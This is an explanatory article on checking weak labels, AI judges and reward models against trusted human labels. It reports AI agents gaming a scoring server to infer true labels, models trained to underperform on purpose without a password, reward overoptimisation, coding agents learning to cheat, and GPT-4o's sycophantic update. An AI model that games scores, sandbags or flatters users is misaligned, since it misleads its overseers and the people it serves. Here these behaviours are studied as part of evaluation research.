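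The agents had no direct access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server and receive a PGR score as often as they liked. An agent could therefore learn a true label by changing its prediction on one item and checking whether the score rose. Some agents did this for the items they were least sure about. Another tactic was to train with many random seeds and use the best-scoring model to teach the next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 may be too high.

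Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, after the researchers retuned its settings. The second method they tested reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

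One of the agents' methods resembles the Rogan-Gladen correction without the trusted sample. It estimates the teacher's true and false positive rates, letting them vary with features such as the teacher's confidence, and then uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model is 80% confident that reply A is better, but the teacher, which is right 60% of the time, chooses B. The odds in favour of A are

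$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.7$$

so A still has a 73% chance of being better, and the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model were only 55% confident, the chance would be 45% and the weak label would stand.

Without trusted labels, the method has to estimate the teacher's error rates by comparing the weak labels with the strong model's predictions. If the teacher and the strong model make the same mistake, the method counts their agreement as evidence that both are right.

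This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. The strong model's preferences between replies were too slight to correct many labels, as in the 55% case. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by having the model choose A or B in a single token. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the "most effective" one, but according to the technical report, it was the one that scored 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore still work at that scale.

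### Measuring the student's correction

A student's correction has no margin of error, and its disagreements with the teacher don't reveal which of them is right. On a yes-or-no task, let *d* be the share of items on which they disagree and *q* the share of those on which the student is right. The student's gain in accuracy is

$$d\,(2q-1)$$

A developer can measure *d* without trusted labels, but needs them to measure *q*. If the two models disagree on 20% of items, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 20 percentage points above its teacher's to 20 points below.

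A small number of trusted labels can show whether the student is more accurate than the teacher, because only the items on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the student is right on 83% of the disagreements and is 13 points more accurate than the teacher overall. With 200 trusted labels on randomly chosen disagreements, the standard error of the estimated gain is about 1.1 points, compared with about 3 points if the same number of labels is spread over all items.

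The same limit applies to choosing between teachers. Li and Cai construct two cases that have the same inputs, student and pair of teachers, and differ only in the true answers. In one case, training on the first teacher's labels cuts the mean squared error from 11.25 to 8.25. In the other, it raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. Training on the second teacher's labels has the opposite effect in each case. Because the unlabelled data cannot distinguish the cases, deciding whether to train on a given teacher's labels requires trusted labels or further assumptions. The number of trusted labels needed to weight the teachers depends mainly on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student's internal representation.

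A developer can also combine weak-label training with PPI by using the student as the proxy and correcting its labels with a trusted sample not used in training. Suppose a task has equally many "yes" and "no" answers and both models err equally often in each direction. GPT-2's labels, at 64.7% accuracy, would have a correlation of 0.29 with the trusted labels and an efficiency factor of at most 1.1. Its student's labels, at 77.9%, would have a correlation of 0.56 and a factor of up to 1.5. Training on weak labels would then reduce the number of trusted labels needed, and the corrected estimate would stay unbiased even if the student had copied some of its teacher's mistakes.

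### Models that underperform on purpose

These methods rely on the student using what it knows once training points it towards the task. A model might instead hide an ability, which could make weak labels useless. A model that gives the same answers as its weak teacher already fits the teacher's labels as well as possible, so training on them does not push it to improve.

Researchers have trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor code of a much smaller model, Pythia 1B, whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations without the password recovered most of its coding ability, as did reinforcement learning.

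A few trusted demonstrations can succeed here because they contradict the weak answers the model has learned to imitate. Labels from the weak model would only reinforce that imitation. But the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to make the model perform poorly, so more fine-tuning may easily undo the effect. A model that recognised the demonstrations as training data could learn to perform well on similar items and continue to underperform elsewhere. A developer would need trusted labels on the model's answers in ordinary use to detect this.

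## Observations from repeated optimisation and deployed systems

A correction that was accurate before training can become wrong, because training changes the model's answers and tends to favour the ones the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's quality and the judge's error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People label 200 random answers and find that the judge's average error is close to zero, so there is no average error to subtract from the scores. The developer then has the model write 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept answers score 3.5 on average, but half of that is the judge's error, which overrates them by almost 1.8 points.

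A careful developer could learn from the trusted labels that about half of any high score is error. But only about 1 in 200 random answers scores as high as a typical kept answer, so the labels contain almost no direct evidence about the answers the developer will use.

In this example, quality still rises as the selection gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that quality falls only with a different kind of error. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers are already far too long. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which true quality can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

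### How true quality changes during optimisation

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

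The small model's reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far the language model had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

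Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A few hundred trusted labels would therefore have been too few to train one of these reward models without other data.

The experiment leaves out mistakes in human labels, because the stand-in's scores were correct by definition. The stand-in and the small reward models also had the same architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a person and a model.

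Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that

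$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A low *p* means that comparisons on one prompt help little with another.

If *p* is 1 and the developer has 200 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.0, so the limit stops rising once the model has moved 6 units. With 200,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 12.9 units. A thousand times as many labels therefore allow about twice as much useful movement but raise the highest possible gain by less than 50%.

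The test of the rule used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. The peak true reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ clearly didn't.

The researchers increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. The evidence is also limited because they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and found each peak using the true reward, which a developer can't see.

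### AI judges on newer models' answers

A judge can also go out of date even when nobody trains against it, because developers release new models that write different answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this using olympiad-style maths problems with answers that a program can check. They trained judges on solutions from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and tested them on solutions from mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. In each test, the judge had to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one by the same model.

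All three judges were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions under all three training methods, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The drop may have occurred because the judges' training was out of date or because the stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot.

Retraining helps to separate the two causes. Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those solutions than judges trained on the weaker models' solutions. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on the stronger models' solutions and retraining recovered only 0.3, so the main cause was probably difficulty. For another version, accuracy fell by 5.5 points and retraining raised it by 7.0, so new labels were clearly worth having.

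Replacing the old judges with retrained ones did little harm when judging older models' solutions. The retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones on these solutions.

New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. The judge was up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions absent from its training data than on new solutions to familiar questions. A developer who changes the benchmark should therefore collect new trusted labels even if the models stay the same.

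These figures probably understate the problem in training, because none of the tested models had learned to score well with these judges. They also measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the judge's bias has changed.

### Fresh labels, reweighting and limits

The most direct remedy is to label the model's current answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole training process four times, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large reward model labelled them, and a new reward model learned from the labels.

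In the first round, the true reward eventually collapsed below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even after the model had moved just as far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small decline remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. Under their assumptions, splitting the same total movement into *k* rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

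Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best. Part of that advantage may come from having 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first, which was also trained on 1,000, so labelling current answers helps even without increasing the number of labels.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. A model that had already learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover with further training, even though the new reward model was better. Fresh labels may therefore come too late if the developer keeps training the same model.

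At $5 per comparison, 4,000 human labels would cost $20,000. Tasks whose answers a program can check, such as ABC-Align's maths problems, avoid this cost.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid collecting new labels by reweighting the old ones. A reward model usually can't match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the answers in its training data. Even with unlimited labels on the starting model's answers, that fit can be wrong for the current model's answers. Their method therefore retrains the reward model as the language model trains, giving more weight to answer pairs that the current model would be more likely to write.

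On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a reward model in place of people. The weights can't explain much of this gain, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from becoming extreme. A pair that is a billion times less likely under the current model then gets a weight of about 0.98 instead of nearly zero.

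A second change in the method seems to matter more. The usual penalty keeps the model close to where it started, but Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference point to a more recent version of the model. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that old labels can replace new ones, and the overlap problem is a theoretical reason to doubt it.

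Developers can also limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. This needs no new labels, but it doesn't make the feedback more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve of true reward against distance, without raising the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The best limit is at the peak of that curve, which developers can find only with trusted labels.

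### Stopping rules

A stopping rule needs a signal that the training isn't optimising. *EvalStop* (2026) compares a rule based on separate evaluations with one that stops when the training loss levels off. The loss levels off at about the same point whether or not the model is exploiting its reward, so only about 52% of the loss-based rule's stops were justified, compared with more than 91% for the evaluation-based rule with realistic noise in the evaluations. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, but evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

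*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a detector found signs of reward exploitation gave better results than using a KL penalty. The evidence is weaker because GPT-4 both judged the results and helped identify exploitation, so any problem GPT-4 tends to miss would affect both.

If the separate evaluations use human labels, frequent checks are expensive. Suppose a developer spends $20,000 to label 200 random answers at each of 20 checkpoints, and about 80% are acceptable. The difference between two checkpoints then has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the developer would often miss a 5-point fall. The highest of the 20 scores would also tend to be too high by chance, so the developer should label a new sample from the chosen checkpoint before reporting its quality.

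Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied models that learn to cheat on coding tasks. They found that the initial rate of cheating doesn't determine when cheating takes over, and that the timing varies considerably even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of likely times. They used it to find orderings of the training tasks that let a model train 96.6% longer before cheating took over. Such forecasts could help developers decide when to concentrate their checks, but they cover only cheating that a detector can recognise.

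### Amazon's search test

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes a commercial use of prediction-powered inference. An Amazon shopping application in India received many searches that mixed Hindi and English, and the team wanted a language model to rewrite them. One version translated the searches and corrected errors. A second also kept Indian terms, such as "kurti", that appear in the product catalogue.

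The team had only a few days before a major sale and no dedicated annotators. In two hours, experts labelled the results of 100 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results of 8,400 others. The table shows the estimated share of the top four results that were relevant, with partial matches counted as irrelevant. The authors shifted the published figures by a random amount to keep the real ones confidential:

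| Estimate | Original search | First rewriting | Second rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| AI judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

A live test then compared all three systems. Daily sales rose by 4.1% with the first rewriting and 1.7% with the second, and Amazon adopted the first. Divekar and Majumder conclude that the method had correctly predicted how the systems would rank.

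The team would have chosen the second rewriting if it had used the AI judge alone, so the human labels were useful, but the case for the correction is much weaker. The paper gives six comparisons, covering the top one, two and four results under strict and loose definitions of relevance. The first rewriting scored higher in all six using the human labels alone, but in only three using the corrected estimate. The team would therefore have made the same choice, with less ambiguity, from the human labels alone.

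The corrected estimates for the two rewritings never differed by more than 0.9 points, which is probably within the sampling error of 100 searches. The paper is inconsistent about the outcome, presenting the first rewriting as the predicted winner but stating in its list of lessons that the second "initially appeared superior in offline analysis".

Agreement with the sales test is also weak evidence for the method. A random ordering of three systems would match the sales ranking one time in six. Sales depend on more than relevance, so the test can't show whether the estimated percentages were accurate.

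A better test of accuracy used a public dataset in which every search had human labels. With 30 trusted searches, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments to the human labels lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, an efficiency factor of about 1.6. But another table in the paper gives the error with Claude's judgments as 4.45 in what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean no gain. The team also used the same trusted labels to calibrate Claude's scores and to correct the estimate, which can hide some of Claude's error.

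In a later summary, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) warns that the correction could get worse if new searches come to differ from the labelled ones. Searches change with seasons and fashions, so the 100 labels from before the sale would need replacing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Amazon's team asked experts the question it needed answered and used the results. OpenAI also had expert opinions before it released an update to GPT-4o, but it gave more weight to other evidence. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

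The main source, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model update that combined several changes, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

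OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, though none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

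The user test couldn't expose the flaw in the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. The reward came from users' immediate reactions, and the test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If people like being flattered, a flattering model does well on both. Testing with more users would have made the result look more certain without removing this bias.

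The expert testers were the closest thing to a source of trusted labels, but they had not scored a random set of answers for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no sycophancy rates to compare between the old and new models. Suppose 4% of the old model's answers were sycophantic and 10% of the new model's were. Careful labels on 200 random answers from each model would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference, but only if someone had thought to label for sycophancy.

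OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavioural problems even when metrics are good. It also planned an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback.

The account doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the company changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, it would have to retrain the model without the new reward and compare the results. The testers were right in this case, but the account doesn't cover the times when testers doubted a model that turned out to be fine, so it doesn't show that expert impressions are generally reliable.

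Companies also choose which cases to publish. They have reason to write about a successful product or explain a failure that millions of people noticed, but few have reason to describe a correction that made no difference or a biased judge that nobody noticed. Case reports can therefore show how a method succeeds or fails, but not how often it does.

### How laboratories and institutes check automated graders

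Readers of a published evaluation need to know how closely its automated grader matches careful human judgment, but published checks often measure something else. The most useful report would give the number of human labels, how the evaluators chose which items to label, and a corrected rate with its margin of error.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on graders built on the company's own Claude models. Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts and compared the results. The even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. People who looked into this gap found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked.

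The comparison was useful because it showed that the graders applied different standards. But it can't reveal errors that both models make, and models from different companies do share errors, as Kohli's panel of nine judges showed. It also can't be used to correct the published score. Human labels on 250 random items would cost about $1,250 at $5 each. They would give a corrected rate with a margin of error of about 4 points, assuming a yes-or-no grade and a judge as good as the one in the running example.

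RAND, an American research institute, compared its automated graders with experts. The average size of the error ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points, depending on the grader. The best grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. However, the average size of an error, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether a grader scores too high or too low, so readers can't use it to correct a result.

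The UK AI Security Institute has proposed fitting one statistical model to human and automated grades together (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *Skewed Score*). The model estimates how the automated grader's scores differ from people's, and how that difference varies with features such as the type of answer. According to the institute's summary, *LLM judges on trial*, the same analysis also answers the evaluation's main question, so evaluators don't need a separate study of the grader. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a similar framework that can also correct for the biases it finds, but demonstrates it on simulated examples. With either method, evaluators still have to collect human grades, and collect new ones when the models or the questions change.
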